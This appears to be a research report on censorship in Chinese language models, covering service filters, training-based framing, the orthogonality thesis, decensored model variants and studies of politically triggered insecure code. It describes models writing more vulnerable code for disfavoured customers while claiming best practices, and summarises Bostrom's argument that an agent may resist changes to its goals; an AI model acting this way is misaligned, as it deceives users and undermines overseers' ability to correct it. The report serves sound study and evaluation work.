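Regulation may not explain every difference between models. In a wider screen, Frank compared models' answers on sensitive Chinese subjects with their answers on close Western parallels, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. Four of the 38 models with usable results restricted the Chinese subjects much more often, including Nova, made by the American company Amazon. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a "thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor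 a permanent part of the model, and Frank's results suggest the same of the other models.

### Blocking outside the model

Filters are easier to identify than trained behaviour because the software sometimes reports what it has done. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded the data passing between their browser and five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each.

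The services blocked questions at three points. They blocked some before the model started, as when Qwen's server returned the error "data-inspection-failed" and labelled the stage as input. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu's chatbot also blocked some questions after searching the web but before answering. The services blocked others while the model was writing its answer or after it had finished. When asked who leads China, Qwen wrote that Xi Jinping does, and the service then replaced this answer with a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content".

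In the recorded traffic, when DeepSeek's or Qwen's service withdrew a reply, it had already sent almost as much text, on average, as in a normal answer. Baidu's service sent the complete reply but sometimes displayed only a word or two. The underlying models had therefore produced text that the companies didn't want users to read.

The next table gives the share of questions that each service blocked at least once.

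| Service | English | Simplified | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Language made little difference, except for Qwen. Three of the services blocked exactly the same questions at the input stage in both Chinese scripts, but a largely different set in English. Lists of forbidden terms would likely produce this pattern, since software can convert one Chinese script into the other automatically, while English terms need separate entries. American models, by contrast, responded differently to the two scripts.

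Input blocks were also very regular, and four of the five services repeated them in all five attempts. But only 29 of the 349 combinations of service, language and question that led to an output block did so every time, because the model wrote a different answer on each attempt and not every answer contained a forbidden term.

These figures leave out refusals by the models themselves. Doubao's service blocked the fewest questions, but in the experiment by Liu and colleagues its model refused more than its competitors. The same blocking occurred in tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so the companies applied their filters beyond the mainland public that China's rules cover.

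Filters also affect software that businesses build on these models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested models with requests involving claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Kimi K3 complied with these requests 64 percentage points less often than with harmless political ones, and Moonshot's server rejected 55 of the 200 China-critical requests. Those rejections can account for at most 27.5 of the 64 points, so more than half of the restriction must come from elsewhere, most likely the model.

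Some filters block questions with no political content. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight Chinese models on questions about company reports. One report, by the clothing company Ralph Lauren, mentioned business disruption from the Hong Kong protests, which triggered the filters of both Zhipu and Moonshot. Such errors were rare, at 18 in 23,736 attempts, and depended on which company's server ran the model. An auditor who uses a Chinese model through another company's server may therefore not encounter the developer's filter, or may mistake the other company's filter for the model's own behaviour.

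### State mandate and inherited data

Each carrier leads to different expectations about how a model should behave.

| Carrier | Effect of language | Local use | Official framing | Findings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Strongest in the language that the state's media and censors dominate | Remains | Likely, even if nobody intended it | GPT and Claude models favour China's government more in Chinese |
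| Post-training | Depends on what the developer trained; may reach every language | Remains | Possible, often in stock phrases, alongside refusals | R1's ready-made answers in English; GLM-Z1's refusals in Chinese of questions it answered in English |
| Service filter | Small, apart from gaps between word lists | Disappears | None, because a filter blocks or replaces whole answers | Qwen's inspection errors; withdrawn answers |

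Of the three carriers, filters are the easiest to connect with the state's rules. Web pages in the training data cannot cause a server to return an inspection error, and under China's standard, developers are to keep a keyword library. However, companies still choose many of the keywords themselves, and no published rule requires them to hide the name of China's leader.

Post-training can explain behaviour that the training text cannot. For example, R1 gave stock answers in English, while V3, which had the same pretraining, mostly did not. It is reasonable to attribute most of this to a deliberate choice by the developer. The weights do not show whether the developer was following an official instruction, guessing what regulators would tolerate or acting on its own convictions.

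In recent audits, the most common case is a Chinese model that answers a question in Chinese and uses official framing. It is also the hardest to explain, because both inherited text and deliberate training would produce it. American models give a rough idea of what inheritance alone can do, and Pan and Xu found that the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. But subtracting the American figure from the Chinese one would not isolate the mandate's effect, because Chinese developers probably use more Chinese text. China's rules also require them to screen that text, so part of what looks like inheritance results from the law.

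Readers found official framing in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen but in none of those from Zhipu's GLM-4. Both companies work under the same law and have access to the same Chinese internet. The law and the available text therefore did not make the framing inevitable, and Alibaba's own decisions about data or training must have contributed.

Researchers could narrow the remaining uncertainty by testing a base model and its finished version on the same questions in several languages. Official framing in the base model would have to come from its pretraining text, and any increase in the finished version would have to come from post-training. Some Chinese companies publish both versions of their open-weight models, so outsiders can run this test without the companies' help.

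## What it would mean for values to be separable from capability

If Alibaba's decisions gave Qwen its official framing, Alibaba could presumably have decided otherwise and still had a good programming assistant. That assumes a model's values and abilities are separable in some sense. Someone who believes this may be making any of these claims:

- *Coexistence*: high capability is compatible with very different values. One company could build an excellent model that gives Verania's official account of the Tolma dam, and another could build an equally good one that blames the concrete.
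- *Editability*: a developer can change a particular model's values while its abilities stay the same. The Veranian developer trains its finished model to blame the earthquake, and the model writes software as well as before.
- *Retained knowledge*: the model still knows, and can use, what it has learned not to say. The engineers' findings about the concrete remain in its weights.

Any of these can be true without the others. Two companies might build equally capable models with opposite values, even if every attempt to turn one model into the other ruined it. An edit might erase the facts about the dam without changing any test score, because no mathematics test would detect the loss. Or training a model to hide those facts might leave them all intact but make the model worse at programming.

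### Bostrom's thesis

The best-known defence of coexistence is a philosophical one, the "orthogonality thesis" in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

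Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. If intelligence included good judgment about what is worth doing, a brilliant agent that only wanted to count grains of sand would be close to a contradiction. Under Bostrom's definition, even someone who believes in objective moral truths can accept the thesis, as long as an agent can plan superbly without grasping those truths. Bostrom allows exceptions for very simple systems, which may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and for a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be unintelligent, which would not stay intelligent for long.

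In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of the examples is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Its definition takes the reward as an input, so the reward can change without changing anything else. A language model, by contrast, has no separate place for its goals. Its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to decline certain questions are spread over the same weights.

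Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice, so it doesn't establish editability. Another argument in the same paper counts against editability. An agent that wants something has a reason to go on wanting it, because otherwise its future self will stop working towards it. A sufficiently intelligent agent might therefore resist changes to its final goals. Coexistence could then hold at every level of intelligence while editing became harder as models improved. The audits give no reason to think that Qwen protects its position on Taiwan in this way.

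### The argument from capable censored models

Chinese models might seem to confirm in practice what Bostrom argued in theory:

1. The law fixes the values of Chinese models.
2. These models are among the strongest open-weight models in the world.
3. So conforming to official values costs little capability.
4. So a model's values are separable from its capability.

The first premise is exaggerated, because China's rules leave most of a model's values unspecified. They don't cover whether a model should tell a user that their business plan is bad, or admit that the code it wrote has failed a test. Moonshot had to decide such things itself, as OpenAI did.

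Bostrom's thesis is about final goals, which affect everything an agent does, whereas the Chinese requirement covers only a narrow range of subjects. Someone who never discusses religion at work doesn't necessarily have different aims in life from their colleagues. Even if the rest of the argument succeeds, it shows only that a narrow restriction does little to reduce a model's capability. A requirement to put the state's interests ahead of the user's in every task might reduce it much more.

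The premise about the strength of Chinese models is largely true, though their exact ranking depends on the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on the new version of its Intelligence Index. This made it the top open-weight model, although its weights were still due within days. The overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports 32 points each for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, but DeepSeek's model beat every other model with published weights on one of the index's coding tests.

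Days earlier, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) had reported that Kimi scored 55 on the previous version of the index, 3 points behind the same leader. The gap grew to 12 points because the tests changed. More of the new index relies on private questions, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time instead, by calculating how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

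Qwen's standing is clearest on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the ranking of 23 November, which IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports, Qwen 3.8 Max came 26th with a rating of 1484 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came 29th with 1482. These places sound worse than they are. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527, and by the usual formula for such ratings its chance of winning a vote against Kimi would be

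$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(1527-1482)/400}} \approx 0.56$$

Voters would still prefer Kimi's answer 44% of the time.

### Why good scores don't show that the values were free

The step from strong models to cheap values is the weakest part of the argument, because the scores hardly touch the restricted subjects. Coding, science and office work each make up a quarter of the Intelligence Index. The remaining quarter consists of two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Suppose that 1% of the questions in those two tests concerned subjects restricted in China, and that Kimi failed all of them. Out of 100 points, it would lose

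$$100 \times 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$$

A model could be useless on Chinese politics and still rank almost as high. Part of the index also rewards models for not making false claims, so refusing to answer might even recover some of the lost points.

When NIST, the American standards agency, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, one of Moonshot's older models, it reported scores for hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and a separate "CCP alignment score" for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. It found the model highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English. A company that chose a model from the capability scores alone would not learn about the censorship.

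The requirement could also hurt a model's performance elsewhere, for example by making it too cautious in ordinary work or by using up training time. Measuring these effects would take a second Kimi, identical except for the political training. A comparison with American models is a poor substitute because so much else differs. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, names computing power and money as disadvantages for Chinese companies, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips. These disadvantages could explain the whole 93-day lag, or the requirement could be responsible for part of it. Skilled engineering may also have made up for any harm the requirement did to performance.

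Kimi's lead over Amazon's Ergo is better evidence that the requirement isn't a great burden, since Amazon doesn't have to satisfy China's regulator. But the American companies with the strongest models keep their weights private, so Ergo doesn't represent the best an unrestricted developer can do.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot says the improvement came mainly from its own architecture. If Kratsios is right, some of Kimi's skill came from a model that never had to meet the Chinese requirement, so Kimi's success would be weaker evidence of what a developer can achieve under that requirement alone. It would also suggest that skills can pass from one model to another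 without most of the political values, which would support separability.

The scores support coexistence for a narrow restriction, since a model from a company subject to China's rules came within about three months of the best public models in coding, science and office work. But they don't support editability, because comparing Kimi with Claude doesn't involve changing either model. Developers who remove the restriction from a finished model test editability much more directly.

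### Is accuracy about Chinese politics a capability?

A Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate, was a Japanese scientist. People usually treat factual knowledge as part of a model's capability, although one could say this error leaves capability intact, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at reasoning. People would call a model less capable if it got drug doses wrong, and Artificial Analysis gives a tenth of its index to factual accuracy. It is hard to see why a Nobel laureate's identity should count for less than other facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol.

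A model can defend or condemn the Chinese government's decision to send the army into Beijing in 1989 without being less capable, because that judgment depends on values. But the number of people who died is a matter of fact, and a model that gets such facts about Chinese politics wrong performs worse. Official framing often mixes facts and values. Calling a detention camp a "vocational training center" makes a false claim about what happens there and also expresses approval of it.

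That doesn't settle whether the model has lost the capability or just doesn't show it. Suppose the Veranian developer builds two models. It trains Model A on all its data, then teaches it to blame the earthquake. For Model B, it deletes every page about the bad concrete before pretraining. When a user asks why the Tolma dam failed, both models blame the earthquake, and an auditor who scores the answers will find no difference.

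Now an engineer asks both models to review plans for a new dam that uses the same concrete mix, without mentioning Tolma. Model A may warn that this mix has failed before. Model B can't draw on the earlier failure and has to rely on its general knowledge of concrete. Model A could also miss the warning if it was trained to reason in every context as though the earthquake had caused the earlier failure. The engineers' findings would then remain in its weights without affecting its work, so retaining knowledge has to include being able to use it.

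An outsider can test for retained knowledge by trying to get the model to state a fact that the tester hasn't given it. The tester might reword the question, switch languages or train the model further on unrelated subjects. For example, the tester could train both models to answer candidly about French and Brazilian politics, then ask who supplied Tolma's concrete. If Model A gives the right name, the name must already have been in its weights. A yes-or-no question would be a bad test because Model B could guess correctly half the time.

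Several restricted models would pass such a test on at least some subjects. GLM-Z1 gave facts in English about subjects it refused to discuss in Chinese. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified 95.2% of requests to express an opinion as non-mobilising, although they had refused some of these requests. Pan and Xu's inaccuracy rates can include both answers where a model withheld what it knew and answers where it didn't know, and the Liu Xiaobo answer could be either.

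The distinction makes no difference to a student in Chengdu who asks one question in Chinese. It matters to anyone who wants to repair the model or who claims that its values were always separate from its abilities. That claim is plausible for Model A, but in Model B the developer enforced a value by removing an ability.

### A restriction that did cost skill

In October 2026, Moonshot deliberately removed hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro and measured the effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that this extra training steadily improved the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data for "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks among the model's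 practice exercises. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

The company then tested versions with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other models on the same test.

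| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

Moonshot could have kept the data and trained the model to refuse hacking requests, which might have been enough for a closed model. But anyone who downloads open weights can train the refusals away and recover the skill. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Refusal training would leave the skill in the weights, so meeting that aim requires a model that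 never fully acquired it.

Much of the hacking skill probably survived because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A programmer who can find a flaw in order to fix it already knows most of what is needed to exploit it. A model usually can't infer a political fact from its other abilities in this way. Being good at programming doesn't help it work out whom the police arrested after a village protest. Deleting text before training should therefore work well against an obscure fact but fairly poorly against a general skill. It would work less well against a famous event than an obscure one, since data that meet China's standard can still contain some forbidden documents.

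The hacking result also weakens the argument from strong Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight rankings after Moonshot had cut its hacking skill. Its overall rank didn't show that loss, and it can't rule out a loss of knowledge about Chinese history either.

### A toolkit for any author

If developers can edit a model's values without damaging it, developers acting for a censor can do the same. This is why Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods, the techniques for making models behave as intended, "purpose-agnostic". Research that makes a model follow its specification more reliably also helps a government that writes the specification.

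Every form of alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so Ball and Hackemann define when it is misused. They count it as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen is misuse by this definition, but refusing to explain bomb-making is not. They concede that cases such as hate speech are harder, because societies disagree about where free speech ends.

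China's internet regulator reportedly expects developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. That is at least ten times the minimum in the published standard. The restrictions may also affect users in other countries, because a company that wants to sell in China might apply them to everyone if separate versions cost more.

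One weakness in this argument is that alignment methods may work better for some values than for others. A model can refuse to give bomb recipes without contradicting anything it has learned, but to maintain an official account of a war, it has to answer follow-up questions consistently with that account, which may conflict with much of its training text.

The most convincing reply is that a censor needs very little of this research. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can ban foreign models. Keyword filters are decades old, and Naseh and colleagues needed only ten political examples to make a small model restrict most of its answers about Taiwan. Censors would still have these tools if researchers stopped working on alignment, but everyone else would lose better protection against terrorists and chatbots that encourage suicide.

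This is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop alignment research, but Ball and Hackemann don't. They want independent tests of what models suppress, competition between models, and more serious discussion of misuse in research papers. Their concern about better methods also still holds, because crude censorship is easy to notice. Users can see an answer vanish, or wonder why a chatbot won't give travel advice about the Great Wall. Better alignment methods would help developers meet both refusal limits in China's standard and leave fewer strange refusals for users and auditors to notice.

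## Experiments that remove the restriction and measure the effects

Developers can remove a restriction with the same training methods that others use to impose one. Several companies outside China have retrained or edited open-weight Chinese models to answer political questions freely, and compared the new version with the original. Because the two versions share an architecture and pretraining, the comparison tests whether a developer can change a model's values without affecting its abilities. If so, the modified model should discuss Tiananmen and perform as well as the original on everything else.

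Even a perfect result couldn't show what harm the restriction may have done during the original training, because the comparison starts from a finished model. Making a model willing to answer also doesn't teach it facts that were missing from pretraining, as they were for Verania's Model B. If asked who supplied the concrete, such a model might well invent a name.

Editing a model's weights without using any new text is a better test of retained knowledge than training it on new answers, because a model trained on new answers about Tiananmen may learn the facts from them. If the model answers correctly after an edit that used no new text, the facts were very probably in the model already.

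### Perplexity's version of DeepSeek R1

The first well-known attempt was R1 1776, a modified version of DeepSeek R1 that the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025 and named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to the technology news site eWeek, experts identified about 300 subjects that the original might censor. Perplexity then collected prompts likely to produce censored answers and trained the model to answer them openly.

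In one before-and-after comparison, a question about Taiwan called for a financial forecast. R1, the original model, gave no forecast and repeated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis, including the risk that China "might retaliate against U.S. firms like Nvidia". An investor would probably have considered R1's answer a failure at financial analysis, but the model was capable of such analysis and did not provide it when the question involved Taiwan.

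Perplexity tested for censorship with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely a model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's public description of the model, *R1 1776*, also reports that the model kept its mathematics and reasoning abilities when the company tested them.

Perplexity's evaluation used several languages and human graders, which makes it better designed than some later ones. But Perplexity chose the subjects, trained the model and marked the answers itself. Its censorship measure also doesn't test accuracy, since an answer full of invented facts may be neither evasive nor sanitised. Political retraining seems unlikely to affect mathematics much, so a mathematics test could easily miss damage to the model's historical knowledge or its writing in Chinese.

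### Two modified versions of one Qwen model

In autumn 2026, two companies released modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B within a week of each other. Interpretic AI published its version on 31 October, after testing it on 113 questions from Pan and Xu's list that were also put to the original. The AI judge classed 98 of the original's answers as censored, compared with 4 of the modified version's.

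Interpretic describes the change only as a "targeted weight edit". *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* points out that, in its description of the model, the company does not name the judge, mention any human check of the answers, or provide a paper or code. Interpretic warns that it tested political questions only in Chinese and that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct. For example, if the modified model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, the judge might still count the answer as uncensored.

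*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* does not mention any test of the modified model's general ability. The fall from 98 to 4 shows that the edit made the model much more likely to answer, but not whether it still programs or reasons as well as before.

Nous Research, an American developer of open models, released its version, Arete-27B, on 6 November and examined accuracy more closely. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a test of 803 prompts in seven categories, from freedom of expression to the environment. For each prompt, Nous took two to four facts from a dated source article and checked whether the answer contained them. It removed any training prompt that overlapped with the test.

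Grok 4.7 judged the answers without being told which model had written them. It had to quote the offending words before marking an answer as propaganda, which meant that the answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own. Nous first graded 25 prompts by hand and revised the judge's instructions three times where its grades differed from the human ones. An answer scored 5 if it stated every required fact, and 0 if it stated none or contradicted any of them. The table gives some of the results.

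| Model | Average score for facts (0–5) | Answers with propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, an American model | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

Inkling was Arete's "teacher", a model whose output helps to train another. Arete may therefore have learned some facts from Inkling, or it may have started to state facts that Qwen already knew. If each of Qwen's propaganda answers scored 0 for facts, the other 78% must have averaged

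$$\frac{2.32}{0.78} \approx 2.97$$

which is almost exactly Arete's score. In that case, Arete needed no new knowledge. It only had to answer the restricted questions about as well as Qwen answered the others. The assumption is too strong, because an answer that states the facts and also endorses the state's conduct counts as propaganda without scoring 0. But retained knowledge could plausibly explain a large part of the improvement.

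Removing official framing doesn't by itself make a model's answers informative. Google's Gemma almost never adopted the Chinese government's account, but it stated fewer of the required facts than either of the other two models. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 stated slightly more of them than Arete, although 15% of its answers contained propaganda.

Nous's stated aim for Arete was to "reinforce Western values", so it replaced one value specification with another rather than making the model neutral. The propaganda score counts only repetition of the Chinese state's account, so a model that repeated an American official account could get a perfect score. This hardly matters for whether a model's values can be edited, because the developer changed them either way, but it matters a good deal to a user who wants balanced answers.

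### The original lean can return

Ozerov found that some modified Qwen models leaned less towards Beijing and endorsed official positions less often, but that the original model's lean "can still creep out". The results were published on 12 October, before Interpretic and Nous released their models, so they cover earlier modifications. They are valuable because Ozerov works for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, while most of the other evidence comes from whoever modified the model.

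Developers can retrain a model only on the questions they think of, so the old behaviour may survive in a language or setting that the new examples don't cover. Frank's experiments suggest how this could happen, since models can recognise a sensitive subject and then respond in very different ways. Retraining may therefore change the usual response without changing the recognition, and the official answer could return when the question comes in an unusual form. Further training can erode a restriction, as Ball and Hackemann point out, and it can also erode the effects of retraining that removed one.

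The language used for testing can make the removal of censorship look more successful than it is. In May 2025, SpeechMap, a public research project, tested an earlier generation of Qwen and found the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English, and only inconsistent censorship in Finnish. A modified version might therefore pass a test in Finnish mainly because the original had little censorship to remove in that language.

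In December 2025, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing made a much stronger claim for a modified Qwen model. Its *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) claims "identical behavior on non-censored prompts", with no new training data and the ordinary safety restrictions intact. If this is accurate, the edit is close to ideal evidence for both editability and retained knowledge. Identical behaviour is hard to prove, however, because any test covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Multiverse published its code and data for measuring censorship and safety, and Nous published its prompts, required facts and scoring instructions, so outsiders can repeat both sets of tests.

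### Political words and insecure code

A political restriction might also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote less secure programs when the request mentioned certain groups or places.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* gives an example in which researchers asked R1 for code to process payments through PayPal. R1 wrote secure, usable code. When they added that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and made errors that stopped the program from running. The response still stated that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

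Another request produced a web application with an administrator's panel but no login check. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that R1 included the check when the researchers sent the same request with a neutral organisation and location.

Such examples are striking, but a model can write good code on one attempt and bad code on the next. The full experiment allowed for this by repeating every request. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* gives the design: 50 programming tasks, 121 configurations of trigger words and five attempts at each combination, for a total of

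$$50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250$$

tests. The researchers scored each program from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% without such words. The often-quoted 50% increase is relative, and the difference for Tibet is about 8 percentage points. Each configuration had 250 tests, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68, so the Tibet figure probably comes from a single configuration. Even if the words had no effect, the highest of 121 results would be about 25% by chance, assuming a true rate of 19% and independent tests. The Tibet result is somewhat higher than that, but it probably exaggerates the effect if CrowdStrike chose it as a striking case.

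In a passage quoted in the legal and security publication Lawfare, CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have led the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and so produce worse work when prompts contained them. It does not conclude that anyone planted the flaws. Lawfare connects the suggested explanation with "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour on others. If that is the cause, the political restriction affected more than its developer presumably intended. CrowdStrike also warns that other models may have trigger words.

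Ordinary training text could produce a similar effect if these names often appeared near poor code or discussions of hacked websites. Testing the base model would help distinguish the two explanations.

*What's in America's Code*, by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, compared four Chinese models with one American model and found that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. One of them, Qwen3-Coder, produced about 130% more vulnerabilities.

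Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score in the test, below that of the American model Claude Opus 4.6. Claude wrote more secure code for the government than for an ordinary user. Booz Allen acknowledges that its evidence doesn't establish that there are backdoors.

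### Changing the customer in one sentence

Hirundo, the company whose audits of Qwen appeared earlier, measured how politics affected the code Qwen wrote, then removed the political behaviour and measured again. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes the experiment. Hirundo ran a small version of Qwen3-Coder itself and asked it thousands of times for the same web service, in which users register, log in and store a private secret. The requests differed only in the phrase in the system prompt identifying who the code was for.

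The model wrote 190 apps for each named customer and 380 neutral ones. Half of the neutral prompts named no customer, and the other half named a local football fan club. Hirundo tested the apps with BaxBench, a public benchmark that attacks each app with ready-made exploits, and counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded.

| Test | Customer of interest | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
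| Exploitable apps | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% |
| Apps that let any user read everyone's secrets | Hong Kong democracy group: nearly half | Neutral: about a third |
| Exploitable apps, with security instructions in the prompt | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral: 59% |

The test with security instructions used only 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 neutral ones. In the other two tests, the smallest group had 190 apps.

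The comparison between the two defence contractors is the most informative, because both do the same kind of work. Luria describes the American customer's app as 19% more likely to be exploitable, which again is relative: the gap is 11 percentage points. Most apps for the Chinese contractor were exploitable too, so the nationality of the customer made a bad result somewhat worse. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance between repeated experiments, is

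$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{190} + \frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{190}} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 points. The usual 95% range for the true gap therefore runs from about 1 to 21 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Hirundo then used "behavioural unlearning", further training meant to remove one behaviour without affecting other abilities. On the company's own 500 questions, the share of answers that were censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. None of the three gaps in the table remained statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the modified model produced working apps and exploitable apps about as often as the original.

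Those ten tasks are useful evidence that the model can be edited, since they test both whether programs run and whether attackers can break them. They don't cover mathematics, history or ordinary writing. A company that wanted a programming model might reasonably be satisfied, but it couldn't infer that the model had kept all its other skills.

Luria concludes that the weakness is in the model's weights and that removing the model's political alignment removes the weakness. The first conclusion is well supported because Hirundo ran the weights itself, without Alibaba's service. The second is less certain because a gap can stop being statistically significant without disappearing.

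What matters is whether the gap shrank. Suppose the modified model had no gap at all between the two contractors. The fall from 11 points to zero would have a standard error of about

$$0.049 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.069$$

An 11-point fall with a standard error of 7 points is not statistically significant. Three gaps shrinking together is stronger evidence than one, because each comparison used different apps, though all the apps came from the same task. Hirundo would need roughly 600 apps per contractor from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point change.

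A gap can also close because the code for the favoured customer gets worse. This matters because, in another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the effect now depended on the customer's type of organisation instead of its country. The unlearning might also have made the model less sensitive to the system prompt in general, in which case the improvement had little to do with the political content.

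Hirundo says it cannot tell whether anyone put the weakness into the model deliberately. It also notes that small models often write vulnerable code, that it chose the US and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases, and that it tested only one model on one task. It picked the task with the clearest gap among 11 in a small first sample, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller.

If the effect is real, the original Qwen3-Coder could write secure code but did so less often for some customers. A benchmark that names no customer would not detect this difference, so the modified model could score the same as the original and still be safer for an American company.

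### Who did the testing

As with the audits, almost everyone who measured these effects has a commercial interest in them. Perplexity, Interpretic, Hirundo, Nous and Multiverse tested their own releases. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software. Booz Allen (2026), which earns much of its income from the US government, recommends banning untrusted models from government use and critical infrastructure.

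These interests make it risky to rely on tests whose makers chose the questions, the judge and the results to emphasise. They don't make the measurements false, though, and Hirundo is fairly frank about its own limits. By 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* had found no third-party replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's results, and no response from the Qwen team.

The evidence that a customer's identity can affect code is somewhat better, because three companies found related effects. Booz Allen and Hirundo both tested Qwen3-Coder, and Hirundo borrowed the football club from Booz Allen's neutral prompts. But all three companies work in or around security, and they used different measures and tasks. Their agreement makes a real effect more likely but doesn't show its size or cause.

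### What a convincing test would need

An independent laboratory could compare three versions of the same model: the original, one with the political restriction removed, and a control retrained to a similar extent on neutral material. The control is needed because any further training can change a model a little. If the control lost as much skill as the version without the restriction, removing the restriction would probably not have caused the loss.

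All three versions should answer the same political questions in Chinese, English and several other languages. Some questions should cover subjects absent from the retraining, because correct answers to those would be evidence that the model had retained the knowledge. Human graders who speak each language and don't know which version wrote an answer should mark willingness, accuracy and framing separately. An AI judge could then grade a larger set if people checked a sample of its decisions.

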